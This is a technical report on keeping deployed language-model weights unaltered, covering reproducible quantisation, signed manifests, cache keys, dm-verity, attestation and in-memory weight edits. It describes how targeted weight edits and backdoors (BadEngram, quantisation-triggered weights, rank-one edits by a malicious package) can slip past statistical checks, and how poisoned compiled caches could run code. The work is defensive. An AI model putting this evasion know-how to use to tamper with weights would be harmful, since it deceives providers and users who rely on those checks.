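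Liu and Tsai tried six builds of llama.cpp but could not reproduce the published 4-bit Qwen2.5 file. The release used for that file, b3772, tailored the quantising code to the processor of the machine that compiled it, so the output also depended on which vector instructions that processor had. For a smaller Qwen2.5 model quantised with the same release, four rebuilds gave three different results, none of which matched the published file. Somebody who receives such a file can't tell whether a mismatch comes from tampering or from an unknown compiler.

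For that smaller model, Liu and Tsai also repeated the earlier conversion, from the developer's checkpoint to the 16-bit GGUF file, and their output matched the published file bit for bit. This is only one case, but it suggests that re-derivation can sometimes extend back to the weights the developer released.

### Why the calibration file has to be saved

These rebuilds used the publisher's own imatrix. Liu and Tsai also tried to recompute the imatrix for Qwen3.5-0.8B from the same weights, text and software release. The new file had the right structure and token counts, but none of its 186 entries matched exactly. The values typically differed by about 0.005% on both Arm and x86, and turning off contraction on the Arm machine made no difference.

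Even such a small change made 141 of the 335 tensors differ from the published ones when they quantised the model with their own imatrix. A publisher therefore needs to keep the imatrix and sign its digest, not just name the calibration text.

A signed digest identifies the calibration data but doesn't show that the data was well chosen. A malicious person quantising the model could choose data that makes the rounding harmful, and an honest person rebuilding the copy from the same data would get the same result.

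### Telling tampering from rounding noise

A verifier who can't reproduce the original build will find differences even in an honest copy. Liu and Tsai tested whether statistics could distinguish these differences from tampering. They measured each difference in standard deviations of the weights in the same tensor.

On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, switching between fused and separate arithmetic changed 0.22% of the weights in a 4-bit copy, typically by 0.014 standard deviations. An attacker who changes a 4-bit code must move it at least one step, which typically shifts the weight by 0.27 standard deviations, about 20 times as much. So a verifier can count the weights that differ by more than 0.1 standard deviations and raise an alarm if there are too many.

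The detection floor is the smallest amount of tampering that this method reliably detects. When the verifier knew which two builds had produced the files, the floor was as low as 0.02% of the weights in a tensor. It rose to 0.1% for pairs of builds that differed more. A verifier who didn't know the build, and had to allow for any of five pairs, could be sure of catching tampering only if it affected at least 0.2% of the model's weights. Even in this fairly small model, an attacker could therefore alter about two million weights without reliable detection.

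This count would miss an attacker who makes a few very large changes, so Liu and Tsai also recorded the largest single difference in the model. It never exceeded 2.36 standard deviations in an honest copy, and moving one code as far as it would go always produced a larger difference.

These floors assume that changes are scattered at random, but an attacker can choose which weights to change. In blocks with small scales, one quantisation step changes a weight very little. An attacker could alter 4.7 million such weights without triggering any of the tests, although the effect on the model would be limited because each change is so small.

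A targeted edit is more dangerous. The model has a row of weights for each token it can produce, and it multiplies its internal state by that row to get the token's score. The token with the highest score is the most likely to come next. Liu and Tsai picked one token and moved many of the weights in its row one step each in the direction that raised the token's score. No weight moved by more than 0.1 standard deviations, so the count didn't rise. Given the words "the opposite of hot is", the altered model continued with "hot".

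The same method changed the answer to a factual prompt but failed on a third prompt, a simple sum. Changing one word on a chosen prompt is also much easier than planting a general backdoor. Still, the two successes show that the statistics can't rule out a deliberate attack. The BadEngram backdoor described earlier changed 0.019% of a model's weights, a tenth of the floor for a verifier who doesn't know the build. A count over the whole model could easily miss an attack of that size, though a separate count for each tensor might catch it.

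Liu and Tsai conclude that verification should be based on exact re-derivation, where any change produces a mismatch. This seems right. The statistics may help an investigator judge whether an unexplained mismatch probably has an innocent cause, but they aren't sufficient grounds for approving a file for serving.

### Checking only a sample of blocks

Re-deriving a whole model takes time, so a verifier might re-derive only a random sample. In llama.cpp's 4-bit formats, the software can quantise each group of 256 weights independently, so a verifier can rebuild just the sampled groups and compare them with the copy.

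A model with 70 billion weights has about 273 million such groups. Call this number N, and suppose an attacker has altered m of them. If the verifier checks k groups at random, the chance of missing every altered one is approximately

(1 − k/N)^m ≈ e^(−km/N)

where the second form holds when k is much smaller than N. For a 95% chance of detection, the chance of missing them all has to fall to 5%, so k must be about 3 × N/m (3 being roughly the natural logarithm of 20). With 1,000 altered groups, that comes to 3 × 273,000, or about 820,000 checks. The number grows quickly as the attacker alters fewer groups:

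| Altered groups | Checks for a 95% chance of detection | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 820,000 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 8.1 million | 3% |
| 10 | 71 million | 26% |
| 1 | 260 million | 95% |

As with Runway's sampled hashes, a small, careful edit is the hardest to catch. One row of an output layer has only a few thousand weights, or a few dozen groups, so a verifier would need to rebuild a substantial part of the model to have a good chance of catching a change to that row.

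The verifier must also confirm that the source weights for each sampled group are genuine. If the provider signed only a digest of each file, the verifier has to download and hash the whole file, which removes much of the saving. A Merkle tree over the source weights would avoid this, but the proofs for 820,000 groups would take up about 0.7 GB if each group had its own. Since the groups are independent, a provider with many idle processors could instead split the full rebuild across them and check every group.

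### A manifest that others can check

Liu and Tsai propose that whoever quantises a model should sign a manifest of all the inputs. For an invented model, with shortened digests, it might look like this:

```
source weights      toy-model, 16-bit           9c41
recipe              format of each tensor       27be
calibration         imatrix file                d605
software            llama.cpp b10603
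build               x86-64, gcc, contraction off
tokenizer           tokenizer.json              08b9
chat template       chat_template.jinja         5e07
result              quantised tensors           f31a
```

The first digest is the one the developer signed, which links the copy to the approved release. The last digest covers only the tensors, because llama.cpp writes the imatrix's local file path into the metadata, and that path could differ between two untampered rebuilds with identical weights. The remaining metadata needs a separate check.

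Independent rebuilders then repeat the conversion and publish signed reports of whether their result matched. The reports go into an append-only public log, so nobody can remove a mismatch without being noticed. Users can check the log instead of rebuilding the copy themselves. If the conversion produces the same output on every rebuilder's machine, one honest rebuilder is enough to expose a tampered copy.

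The idea comes from the reproducible-builds movement, which checks that a program's published source code produces the version people install. By 2026, its tests could reproduce more than 96% of the packages in one version of the Debian operating system. Many of the differences its volunteers had to remove were incidental, such as timestamps. In a quantised model, the differences are in the weights themselves, so developers can't strip them out before comparing copies. They have to make the arithmetic consistent or record the build precisely enough to repeat it. Turning off contraction removes most of the inconsistency, but the record still has to include the software release and that setting.

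Outside rebuilders need the source weights. A provider that keeps its weights private would have to run its own rebuilders, preferably on machines that the quantisation team can't control. That would protect the provider against one compromised tool or employee, but customers would still have to trust the provider's account of the result.

Re-derivation also cannot detect source weights designed to misbehave only once quantised, because an honest rebuild will match the quantised copy perfectly. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) built such weights in *Mind the Gap*.

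### The IETF draft

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a different signed record. It describes a chain of signed records from the training data to each output of the model, with an optional link for quantisation. The paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and is not a standard.

In the version from March 2026, that link contains the digests of the source weights and the quantised file, the name of the quantisation method, and the name and digest of the conversion software. It also gives the average and largest error that quantisation introduced in each layer. A verifier can reject the copy if a layer has an unusually large error, which might indicate tampering.

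| Information | Sharif's draft | Liu and Tsai's manifest |
|---|---|---|
| Digest of the source weights | Yes | Yes |
| Recipe | Name of the method only | Format of each tensor |
| Calibration data | No | Digest of the file |
| Software | Name and digest of the program | Release |
| Build settings | No | Yes |
| Main test | Error in each layer | Exact rebuild |

A verifier who has both sets of weights can repeat the error test without knowing anything about the build. The test should expose a replaced layer or a copy made from the wrong model. But Sharif lets each implementation decide how much error to accept, and Liu and Tsai point out that a targeted edit can stay within such limits.

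The digest of the quantising program identifies the program exactly, but a rebuilder who doesn't already have the program can't work out from the digest how to compile it. A provider could fix this by storing the program itself, along with the calibration file. The two proposals would also work together, with the error test as a quick first check and the exact rebuild as the deciding check.

### GPTQ, AWQ and other GPU-based methods

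llama.cpp quantises models on ordinary processors. Serving clusters often use GPTQ and AWQ, which normally run on GPUs, and Liu and Tsai tested neither. They suspect that these methods may not give a unique result on different machines.

Quantising the same weights twice may not produce identical copies. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) explains that GPU routines add numbers in different orders, and that in floating-point arithmetic (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). GPTQ is especially sensitive to these differences because it quantises a matrix one column at a time and adjusts the remaining columns to compensate for each rounding error. If one weight rounds the other way, many of the weights that follow can change too.

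Helcig, Killian and Alistarh (2026) measured this effect in *SHq* while quantising an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to 3 bits with GPTQ. On the same type of GPU, with the same code and inputs, the results were identical, and every weight still matched when they repeated one run a week later. On a different type of GPU, 41–42% of the weights changed. Halving the number of columns that GPTQ processes together, which only changes the order of the additions, had the same effect on a single type of GPU.

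All these copies worked about equally well. Helcig and colleagues compared each copy's predictions with the original model's and found no significant difference between the copies by their criteria. So quality tests couldn't identify which copy came from the approved process. Statistical tests on the weights probably couldn't either, since harmless variation affects nearly 200 times as large a share of the weights in these copies as in the 4-bit GGUF copy.

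Re-deriving the quantised copy did work on matching hardware. A provider that uses GPTQ could record the GPU type and every setting, keep the software in a fixed container image, and run the conversion twice on separate machines. It would need to keep some GPUs of that type for as long as it might want to repeat the check. However, this evidence comes from one model and one configuration, and a new driver or library version might also change the result.

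*Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which develops proofs that a provider ran a model correctly, offers some further evidence that quantisation can be reproducible. Ten repeats of one quantisation setup on a GPU, with the same random seed, gave matching fingerprints for both the calibration data and the weights. An earlier set of four runs had included one mismatch, but the data needed to explain it no longer existed. Saving the inputs and outputs of every run, including failures, would make such mismatches easier to investigate.

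A manifest should also record the random choices made during quantisation. The method in *REAL-Q* (2026) gives the same result each time for a fixed set of calibration text, but the software picks that text at random from a larger collection. Five different seeds produced copies of almost equal quality. The manifest should therefore include the seed or, better, a digest of the selected text.

AWQ may be easier to reproduce than GPTQ. According to *Towards Green AI* (2026), it uses calibration data only to find the most active parts of each layer, then scales and rounds the weights without GPTQ's repeated corrections. But those measurements come from running the model, as does the imatrix that Liu and Tsai couldn't recompute. Saving the measurements and signing their digest might solve the problem, though this needs testing.

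The 8-bit conversion that engines such as vLLM can do while loading a model should be the simplest to reproduce. If the scale depends only on the largest weight in a block, the conversion has no sums that could vary with the order of addition and no calibration data to save. In Liu and Tsai's tests, the similarly simple Q8_0 format matched across processors except in the blocks of zeros. A provider could check whether its own GPUs are equally consistent by quantising one release on two of them and comparing the digests.

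If a quantised copy cannot be rebuilt exactly, Liu and Tsai suggest using attestation. The provider would run the quantiser on protected hardware, which would sign a statement of which program ran and which inputs it received. This requires trust in the hardware maker. It also shows only that the approved program ran, so somebody still has to check that the program does nothing except quantise.

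## What keeps a cached copy unchanged until it is loaded?

A server that has verified its weights, or made a quantised copy of them, usually keeps the files on disk for the next start. Suppose it checks the 140 GB model against the signed manifest on Monday. On Wednesday, someone with access to the machine overwrites 4 KB of one file. On Friday, the engine crashes, restarts and loads the cached files without checking them against the manifest again, because the server's records show that the model has already passed.

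Such records can be misleading even without an attacker. Kliukovkin recommends filing each verification result under the digest of the content, never under the model's address, because the bytes at an address can change. But a stored digest describes only the bytes that the server hashed, and the cached files may change before they are loaded. To protect a later load, the provider has to stop people from changing the files, hash them again before loading, or have the operating system check each block that the engine reads.

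### Limiting who can write

An engine only needs to read the approved weights. The provider can run the downloader under an account that owns the weight directory and the engine under another that can only read it. In Kubernetes, mounting the directory read-only in the engine's container has the same effect. An intruder who takes over the engine then can't change the weights it will load at the next start.

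These restrictions don't protect the cached copy from other containers with write access, an administrator of the machine, a failing disk, or a cloud operator who controls the underlying storage.

vLLM needs write access to some of its own caches, where it saves compiled code. vLLM's *Security* guide tells operators to restrict these directories so that only the account running vLLM can read and write them. This keeps other users out, but not an intruder inside vLLM. The approved weights should therefore be in a separate directory that the engine can't change.

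### Hashing again at load

Hashing the files just before each load catches changes that permissions failed to prevent. Hashing 140 GB would take about 20 minutes on the slow disk in the KServe tests, and perhaps 20 seconds on a fast local drive with several processor cores.

Many tools, including the example code from Spoczynski and Melara, hash the files and then let the engine read them again, so an attacker can swap a file between the two reads.

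*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (Li, Ma and Yan, 2026) describes a loader that reads each weight, tokenizer and configuration file into memory once, hashes that copy and passes the same bytes to the inference engine. The loader runs inside a virtual machine protected by Intel TDX, a processor feature that isolates the machine's memory from the operator of the host. A private adapter (a small set of extra weights that specialises the model) arrives encrypted, and the loader decrypts it in memory without writing it to disk.

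Holding whole files in memory can use a lot of it. With an 8-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per weight, or about 4 GB, the process's memory use peaked at 24.4 GiB, but Li and colleagues don't separate the loader's share from the rest of the engine's use. The service was ready 29 seconds after receiving the adapter's key. They give no time for a load without hashing, so it is unknown how much time the check adds.

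A provider could use less memory by loading one tensor at a time, but it would then need signed digests for individual tensors as well as for files.

### Checking every read with fs-verity

Linux's fs-verity feature can also check an individual file's data as a program reads it, using a Merkle tree that usually has 4 KB blocks.

According to the Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity* page, the kernel protects a file when a program requests it. The kernel makes sure that nobody has the file open for writing, then builds the hash tree and stores it with the file. It then refuses all writes to the file, even from accounts with write permission. Whenever it reads blocks of the file from disk into memory, it hashes them and compares the hashes with the tree. If a block doesn't match, the read fails.

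This shows only that the file hasn't changed since somebody switched on the protection. To check that the file is approved, trusted software gets its digest from the kernel and compares it with a signed one. The kernel can return the digest at once, however large the file is, because it has already built the tree. If somebody has since altered the data on disk, a later read of the altered data will fail.

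To use fs-verity for model weights, the provider has to add a second digest for each file to the signed manifest. The file's ordinary SHA-256 digest won't work because fs-verity's digest also covers settings such as the block size. Each server must also build its own hash trees, because the current version of fs-verity can't accept a tree that arrives with the download, and a copied file loses its protection. A new server therefore still hashes the whole model once, but later restarts need no separate hashing pass.

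A person with access to the directory can still rename, delete or replace a file protected by fs-verity. The loader should therefore check the digest of the file it has opened, and reject any file that lacks that protection. The kernel's optional signature check doesn't stop an attacker from swapping two correctly signed files, which could allow a rollback attack.

Protecting a file may also slow its loading. Some fast loaders use direct I/O, which bypasses the kernel's memory cache. Direct I/O would also bypass the check, so the kernel falls back to ordinary reads for protected files.

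### The dm-verity tree for a 140 GB model

A second Linux feature, dm-verity, protects a whole read-only disk or disk image with one hash tree. The provider packs the release into an image, computes the tree and gives each server the root digest.

A SHA-256 digest takes up 32 bytes, so a 4,096-byte hash block holds 128 of them. For 140 GB of data, the tree has four levels:

| Level | Contents | Blocks | Size |
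|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Weights and other release files | 34,179,688 | 140 GB |
| 1 | Digests of the data blocks | 267,029 | 1.09 GB |
| 2 | Digests of the level 1 blocks | 2,087 | 8.5 MB |
| 3 | Digests of the level 2 blocks | 17 | 70 kB |
| 4 | Digests of the level 3 blocks | 1 | 4 kB |

The tree adds 1.10 GB, or about 0.8%. The root digest is the hash of the single block at level 4 combined with a fixed value called a salt.

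Suppose the engine reads data block 20,000,005, counting from zero. The kernel does the following:

1. It hashes the data block and compares the result with entry 5 of block 156,250 at level 1.
2. It hashes that level 1 block and compares the result with entry 90 of block 1,220 at level 2.
3. It hashes that level 2 block and compares the result with entry 68 of block 9 at level 3.
4. It hashes that level 3 block and compares the result with entry 9 of the level 4 block.
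5. It hashes the level 4 block and compares the result with the root digest.

The digest of the next data block is in the same level 1 block, which the kernel has just verified, so the kernel needs to compute only one hash to check it. This is true of 127 of every 128 blocks when an engine reads the files from beginning to end. Loading the whole model this way means hashing about 141 GB, only slightly more than an ordinary check of the files, but scattered reads are slower.

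In the example at the start of this section, dm-verity would have stopped Friday's load with a read error at the altered block. The attacker couldn't have avoided this by altering the stored digests to match unless they also changed the root digest. The Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page warns that the root digest must come from a trusted source, because there is no digest above it in the tree to check it against. The operator can supply it in the kernel's startup settings, or have the kernel check a signature on it against a list of trusted keys.

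Some dm-verity options weaken its protection. With `ignore_corruption`, the kernel logs a bad block and returns it anyway. With `check_at_most_once`, the kernel checks each data block only on the first read, which saves work but misses later changes made while the machine is running. If the server had read the whole image through dm-verity on Monday with this option on, the kernel would have accepted Wednesday's altered block on Friday. Error correction is more useful for failing disks. The kernel repairs a damaged block from spare data, then checks the result against the hash tree.

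The kernel documentation recommends dm-verity for read-only filesystems and fs-verity for files on a writable filesystem that are updated separately. dm-verity therefore suits a server dedicated to one release, while fs-verity suits a shared cache where several models are added and removed. Neither checks the weights again once they are in GPU memory. Both also depend on a trustworthy kernel, so an administrator who can boot a different one can bypass them.

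### Caches that no release manifest lists

These methods all need a trusted digest, but the release manifest contains no digest for weight files that servers create themselves. In an example from LMSYS's *Boost SGLang Inference* (2025), the serving engine SGLang loads Qwen3-8B, quantises it to FP8 and automatically exports the result to a local folder.

Servers keep cached copies because remaking them is slow. LMSYS's *Fast Engine Recovery* (2026) reports that starting Ling-2.6-1T, a model with about a trillion parameters, on eight GPUs took roughly 527 seconds. SGLang spent 495 of those seconds reading the weights from disk and preparing them. Every restart repeated this work and produced the same result.

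SGLang's new Weight Cache Daemon keeps the finished weights in GPU memory instead of on disk. It runs as a separate program, so it stays up when the engine crashes. The restarted engine connects to it and uses the same memory without copying anything, which cuts weight loading to 0.63 seconds and the whole startup to about 32 seconds. Several engines on one GPU can share these weights. A restarted engine still has to check that the cached weights are the ones it should use.

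### What the cache key must contain

Software looks up a cache entry by its key, a short value computed from everything that should determine the entry's contents. If the key leaves something out, the server can load weights made for a different purpose.

The table lists what the key for a quantised weight cache should cover, and what SGLang's daemon compares before an engine uses its weights.

| Part of the key | What can go wrong without it | What SGLang's daemon compares |
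|---|---|---|
| Digest of the source weights | The server reuses a copy of an altered or outdated source | Model path, architecture and revision, but no digest |
| Recipe, including calibration data | The server loads 4-bit weights where the provider approved 8-bit ones | Quantisation method, a hash of its configuration, and number type |
| Software version | A different version expects another layout, or would have rounded differently | PyTorch version |
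| Hardware | The layout suits a different type of GPU | GPU generation |
| Shard layout | A GPU receives another GPU's slice | Number of GPUs, how they divide the model, and each GPU's position |

LMSYS added the software and hardware entries because weights prepared for another type of GPU or another PyTorch version can load without an error and still produce garbage. If any entry differs, the engine reloads the weights from disk. In the mode where the GPU has no room for a second copy, it stops with an error instead.

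The provider should identify cached weights by the digest of the signed manifest, after checking the files against it, rather than by path and revision. If an operator replaces the files in a model's directory without changing the revision setting, every field still matches, and a restarted engine receives the old weights from the daemon. A revision on Hugging Face can be a commit hash, which fixes the files that the hub should send but doesn't show whether somebody changed them after they reached the disk.

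The key must also combine its parts unambiguously. If software joins the number of GPUs to a GPU's position without a separator, "1" and "23" give the same text as "12" and "3". Labelling each part avoids this.

A cache entry with the correct key can still give wrong results if it is incomplete. Some quantisation methods keep part of the information in ordinary Python objects, which a cache that stores only tensors would omit. SGLang's daemon rejects weights quantised with these methods, which include GPTQ, AWQ and FP8 with one scale per tensor. At its release, the daemon accepted only unquantised weights and FP8 weights with one scale per block.

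### Who vouches for a cache entry?

A cache key identifies the inputs to a conversion, not its output. An attacker who can write to the cache can leave the key alone and replace the weights stored under it. The server therefore needs an authenticated record of what each entry should contain. For an invented model, with shortened digests, the record might look like this:

```
source weights    toy-model, 16-bit            9c41
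recipe            FP8, one scale per block     83d0
software          engine and library versions  1f6b
hardware          GPU type                     H100
layout            GPU 3 of 8
cache key         hash of the lines above      4ab7
contents          quantised tensors            d92e
```

If only one server uses the cache, that server can authenticate this record with a message authentication code (MAC), a kind of digest that also depends on a secret key. Without the secret key, an attacker can't compute a new MAC for altered weights. The MAC must cover the whole record. If it covered only the last line, an attacker could take the genuine slice for GPU 4 and store it under the cache key for GPU 3.

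The secret used to authenticate the cache should be stored where the engine can't access it, for example in a security chip that only a small verification program can use. Otherwise an intruder who takes over the engine can alter the cache and authenticate the altered copy.

A MAC is a bad choice for a cache that many servers share, because any server that can verify a MAC can also create a valid one. A single compromised server could then supply altered weights to the whole fleet. A designated build machine should instead quantise the weights and sign the record with a private key, while the other servers hold only the public key. If the provider does this, it might as well add the quantised copy to its approved release, with a separate entry in the manifest.

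Rebuilding is safer than trusting an entry when nobody has signed it, when any part of the key differs, or when an intruder may have had access to the machine. It is also a good option when the conversion is quick. AMD's ATOM engine quantises in memory at every load, so it doesn't need a quantised file on disk that somebody could alter between starts. Rebuilding takes longer because the server must read the larger original and then convert it. A drive that reads 7 GB per second takes 20 seconds to read 140 GB of 16-bit weights, compared with 10 seconds for a 70 GB FP8 copy. The server still has to verify the original files, because the rebuilt copy is only as trustworthy as its source.

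Rebuilding works less well for GPTQ, which needs calibration data and can produce different weights on a different type of GPU. A provider should make the GPTQ copy once, check it by rebuilding it on matching hardware, and then sign it.

When an entry fails its check, the server can delete and rebuild it, so a damaged cache delays startup but doesn't prevent it. But if an attacker damages a shared cache, every server that restarts will rebuild at the same time, which could overload the storage system. Failed checks should trigger an alarm, because operators may otherwise notice only that servers are starting slowly.

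### Compiled caches can run code

Engines also cache compiled programs to save startup time, and an altered program is more dangerous than altered weights. NVIDIA's TensorRT, for example, turns a model into an "engine" file tuned for a particular GPU. Its documentation, *How TensorRT Works*, equates loading an engine file from an untrusted source with running untrusted code on both the GPU and the host, because the format has no sandbox. An attacker who replaces an engine file could take over the server, including any software that checks the weights.

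One kind of engine file includes a copy of the program that runs it, so that later TensorRT versions can still use the file. According to NVIDIA's *Engine Compatibility*, TensorRT won't load such a file until the application sets a flag confirming that the operator trusts it. Setting the flag doesn't check the file. For servers shared by several customers, NVIDIA's *Security Considerations* recommends building engines on a trusted host and sending them over a "signed, integrity-checked transport".

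A hash in a cached file's name or path doesn't necessarily verify the file's contents. Torch-TensorRT, which connects TensorRT to the PyTorch framework, stores each engine in a folder named after a SHA-256 hash. PyTorch's *Engine Caching* explains that the hash covers the structure of the model's computation, the shapes and types of its inputs, and the compiler settings. It doesn't cover the finished file, so an altered engine keeps its old name. It also doesn't cover the weights, so two fine-tuned versions of one model can share an entry. With recent TensorRT versions, Torch-TensorRT can cache engines without weights and insert the current weights after loading. This helps verification because the server can check the weights separately against the manifest.

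By default this cache is under `/tmp`, a directory where any user of a Linux machine can normally create files. On a shared machine, an attacker might create the cache folder before the engine does and fill it with malicious entries. Operators should move the cache to a private directory.

vLLM is candid about its own caches. It assumes that they are private and loads their contents "without cryptographic integrity verification", even in formats that can run code. Yet vLLM's *torch compile* page suggests copying the whole compilation cache from one deployment to another to save time. The two pieces of advice are compatible only if the copy comes from a trusted build system, as the security guide says it should. A provider that wants to follow both could sign a manifest of the cache directory with the same tool it uses for models.

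AWS's *Compilation Cache* describes how servers running Amazon's version of vLLM, which is for its own AI chips, can fetch compiled programs from a shared network folder. Each program's cache key covers the computation, the input shapes, three software versions, the compiler settings, the type of chip and how the chips are grouped. If two servers save the same entry, the system keeps the first and ignores the second, so a compromised server that saves an entry first could supply the program that all the others run. The key uses MD5, for which researchers can produce collisions, but an attacker with write access to the folder can save a malicious program without one.

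AWS also offers a setting that makes a server stop if it can't find a compiled program in the cache. This prevents unexpected compilation, but the server still accepts whatever the cache contains. AWS suggests that a build team compile a model, test it and publish the result to the shared folder. If only that team can write to the folder, and it signs what it publishes, servers can load compiled code quickly and have some assurance about it. A server that can't get a signed copy can compile its own, although AWS notes that this can take several minutes for a large model.

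### Modelwrap

Tinfoil, a company that serves models on protected hardware, combines dm-verity with attestation in an open-source tool called Modelwrap. The tool is meant to let customers confirm which weights a server can load, even if they don't trust the machine's operator.

When a protected machine starts, the processor measures its software and signs the result. The server reads its weights from disk later, so this attestation alone doesn't keep a cached copy unchanged. Tinfoil (2026) explains that the solution is to include in the measured software both the digest that the weights must match and the code that enforces the match.

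The process has three stages:

1. Modelwrap downloads a particular Hugging Face commit, checks the files against the hub's checksums, and packs them into a read-only disk image. It arranges the files in a fixed way so that anyone who repeats the process should get the same image. It then builds the dm-verity tree and publishes the root digest.
2. Tinfoil puts the root digest in the kernel command line, a short list of settings that Linux receives at startup. The processor's measurement covers this line, so a different root digest produces a different attestation.
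3. When vLLM reads the weights, dm-verity checks each block against the root digest. vLLM needs no changes, and simply receives a read error if a block is wrong.

If an operator alters the disk image, reading it causes an error. Starting the machine with a different root digest, or with a kernel that skips the check, produces a measurement that customers will reject. Tinfoil considered signing the files with Sigstore's tools instead, but a malicious host could change the disk after the signature check.

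Tinfoil published measurements for three models, and nobody else seems to have repeated them. The tree added about 0.8% to each image, which agrees with the calculation for 140 GB. Building an image took 5 seconds for a 549 MB model, about 4 minutes for 183 GB and 13 minutes for 554 GB. At that rate, building the image for the 140 GB model would take a little over 3 minutes and would be done once per release.

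With dm-verity, loading from fast solid-state drives took about 80% longer when none of the files were already in memory, so a 20-second load would take 36 seconds. According to Tinfoil, Linux 6.19 improves these reads by roughly 35%. If that refers to reading speed, the extra time would fall from 80% to about a third. The percentage should also be much lower on a slow disk, where the processor has time to hash each block while waiting for the next. Once the weights are on the GPU, dm-verity is no longer involved and doesn't slow the model's answers.

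### What a customer can check

A customer who wants to use attestation has to do more than look for a valid hardware signature. The customer's software should:

- send a fresh random number and confirm that the signed statement includes it, so that nobody can reuse an old statement;
- check that the signature leads back to the chip maker, and that the firmware is up to date;
- compare the measurement with the one expected for the published software and root digest;
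- confirm that the statement covers the public key of the encrypted connection, so that the prompts go to the machine that produced it.

In the service built by Li and colleagues, the server joins the random number, the connection's public key and several other identifiers into one message, then puts the message's SHA-512 hash in a 64-byte field that the processor signs. The customer and the owner of the private adapter each run the checks themselves. The customer withholds the prompt, and the owner withholds the decryption key, until the server passes.

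For an openly published model, the customer can also run Modelwrap on the public weights and compare the root digests. For a private model, the customer can see only whether the digest has changed since the last check, but that would still reveal a silent switch to a different copy of the weights.

A matching root digest doesn't rule out quantisation during loading, so the customer must also check that the measured software starts the engine with the expected settings.

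Most customers would see much less than this under a draft standard from the research organisation MITRE and two companies, *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026). The standard lets the company running the application inspect evidence about the model weights. The company's end users get the hardware statement for their connection and, in some deployments, a summary of the machine's current status, so they would have to trust the company's claim about the weights.

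Spina and colleagues consider hashing more than 100 GB at startup too slow, so for large models their draft relies on authenticated encryption, which detects altered data during decryption. A server that stores its weights in encrypted form has to decrypt them anyway, so this avoids a separate pass. They describe the assurance as equivalent to hashing, but anyone who holds the key can still substitute another model, and an older model encrypted with the same key will also decrypt without an error. Li and colleagues reduce this problem by including the adapter's expected SHA-256 digest in the data that the encryption authenticates. Spina and colleagues also recommend recording a digest as evidence, which a customer could compare with the approved one if the provider disclosed it.

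Attestation describes the machine at startup. Spina and colleagues point out that a server can pass attestation and then load unauthorised code or have its kernel attacked. With dm-verity, the startup check also covers later disk reads, but only while the kernel remains intact. The draft therefore proposes collecting new evidence at regular intervals.

Harmless updates can also cause a refusal. An automatic update changed three startup entries on one of Li and colleagues' machines, and their verifier correctly refused to release the key, even though the hardware was fully up to date. A provider with a large fleet would have to approve the new measurements before installing an update, or its customers would reject its servers.

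GPUs also need their own attestation. Li and colleagues avoided this by running their service entirely on the CPU, which is too slow for most large models. In a matched test with an 8-billion-parameter model, the protected CPU took an average of 15.1 seconds to generate an answer, while a protected NVIDIA H20 GPU took 0.41 seconds.

### Releasing keys only to approved systems

A developer may want customers to run a private model on their own machines without being able to copy it. In September 2026, OPAQUE, which sells protected computing for AI, released an open specification for this called the Weight Custody Manifest. Under it, the weights stay encrypted until the customer's system shows that it is running approved software.

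The manifest identifies the weights and lists the measurements of the software that may receive the key. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, the manifest must be signed by both the model's builder and the custodian, who runs the key broker that releases the key. When a server starts, it asks the broker for a single-use random challenge. The server returns an attestation of its processor and, if the policy requires it, of its GPU. The attestation covers the challenge, the measured software and a temporary public key.

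The broker checks this evidence against a manifest it already trusts. It can't rely on a manifest supplied by the server, because an attacker could write a permissive policy and sign it with their own keys. If the evidence matches, the broker encrypts the model's key with the server's temporary public key, so that only that server can read it. The server must then renew its permission regularly, or stop serving and erase the key.

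The broker mainly protects confidentiality, so the approved software still has to check that the decrypted files are the right ones. The specification supports this with an optional link to an OpenSSF model signature.

The public demonstration shows only that the decision logic works. Siddique ran it with an approved software measurement and an altered one, and the broker released the key for the first and withheld it for the second. The attestation evidence was synthetic, the key was a placeholder, and no model was loaded. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, adds that the broker and the server ran in a single ordinary Python process. The accompanying test suite passed all 91 cases, but it also uses synthetic certificates and skips the cryptographic checks for GPUs.

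OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. This evidence is more relevant, but it comes from the company that wrote the specification. A provider considering the system should repeat the test on the hardware it plans to use, and include a server that ought to fail.

Even on real hardware, an approved measurement doesn't mean that the software is safe. If the approved serving program has a function that exports the weights, the customer can use it to copy them, as Siddique acknowledges. Researchers have also shown that an attacker with physical access to some protected hardware can extract a signing key from the chip. The attacker can then sign false evidence that the broker can't distinguish from real evidence.

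## Can weights be altered in GPU memory after loading?

Disk checks do not protect the weights after they are loaded into GPU memory, because the GPU reads that copy each time it produces a token. If someone changes that copy, the model can give altered answers for weeks while the files on disk still match the signed manifest.

The security company Eclypsium calls this an "integrity gap" between the verified file and the running model, according to International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026). An attacker whose software has access to the serving process or its host machine can exploit the gap by overwriting the weights. An attacker without that access may still be able to flip bits by running a program on the same GPU to physically disturb the memory cells.

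### Edits from inside the serving process

A model server is usually a Python program that imports many packages, each of which runs with the server's own permissions. In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026), who work for Stealthium, a company that sells GPU-monitoring software, tested what a malicious package could do. Their package attached itself to PyTorch and changed the weights in GPU memory as the model switched from training mode to answering mode. The model then gave a different answer to the same question, although its file on disk hadn't changed.

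The package used rank-one model editing, a method published in 2022 for changing what a model says about one subject. Normally, a layer with weight matrix W turns its input x into Wx. The edit adds a correction made from two lists of numbers, u and v, so that the layer computes

Wx + u(v · x)

where v · x measures how strongly the input overlaps with v. For most inputs the overlap is close to zero, so the output hardly changes. When the input concerns the chosen subject, the overlap is large and the output shifts in the direction of u. General quality tests would probably miss such an edit. A hash would catch it easily, because the correction can change nearly every number in the matrix.

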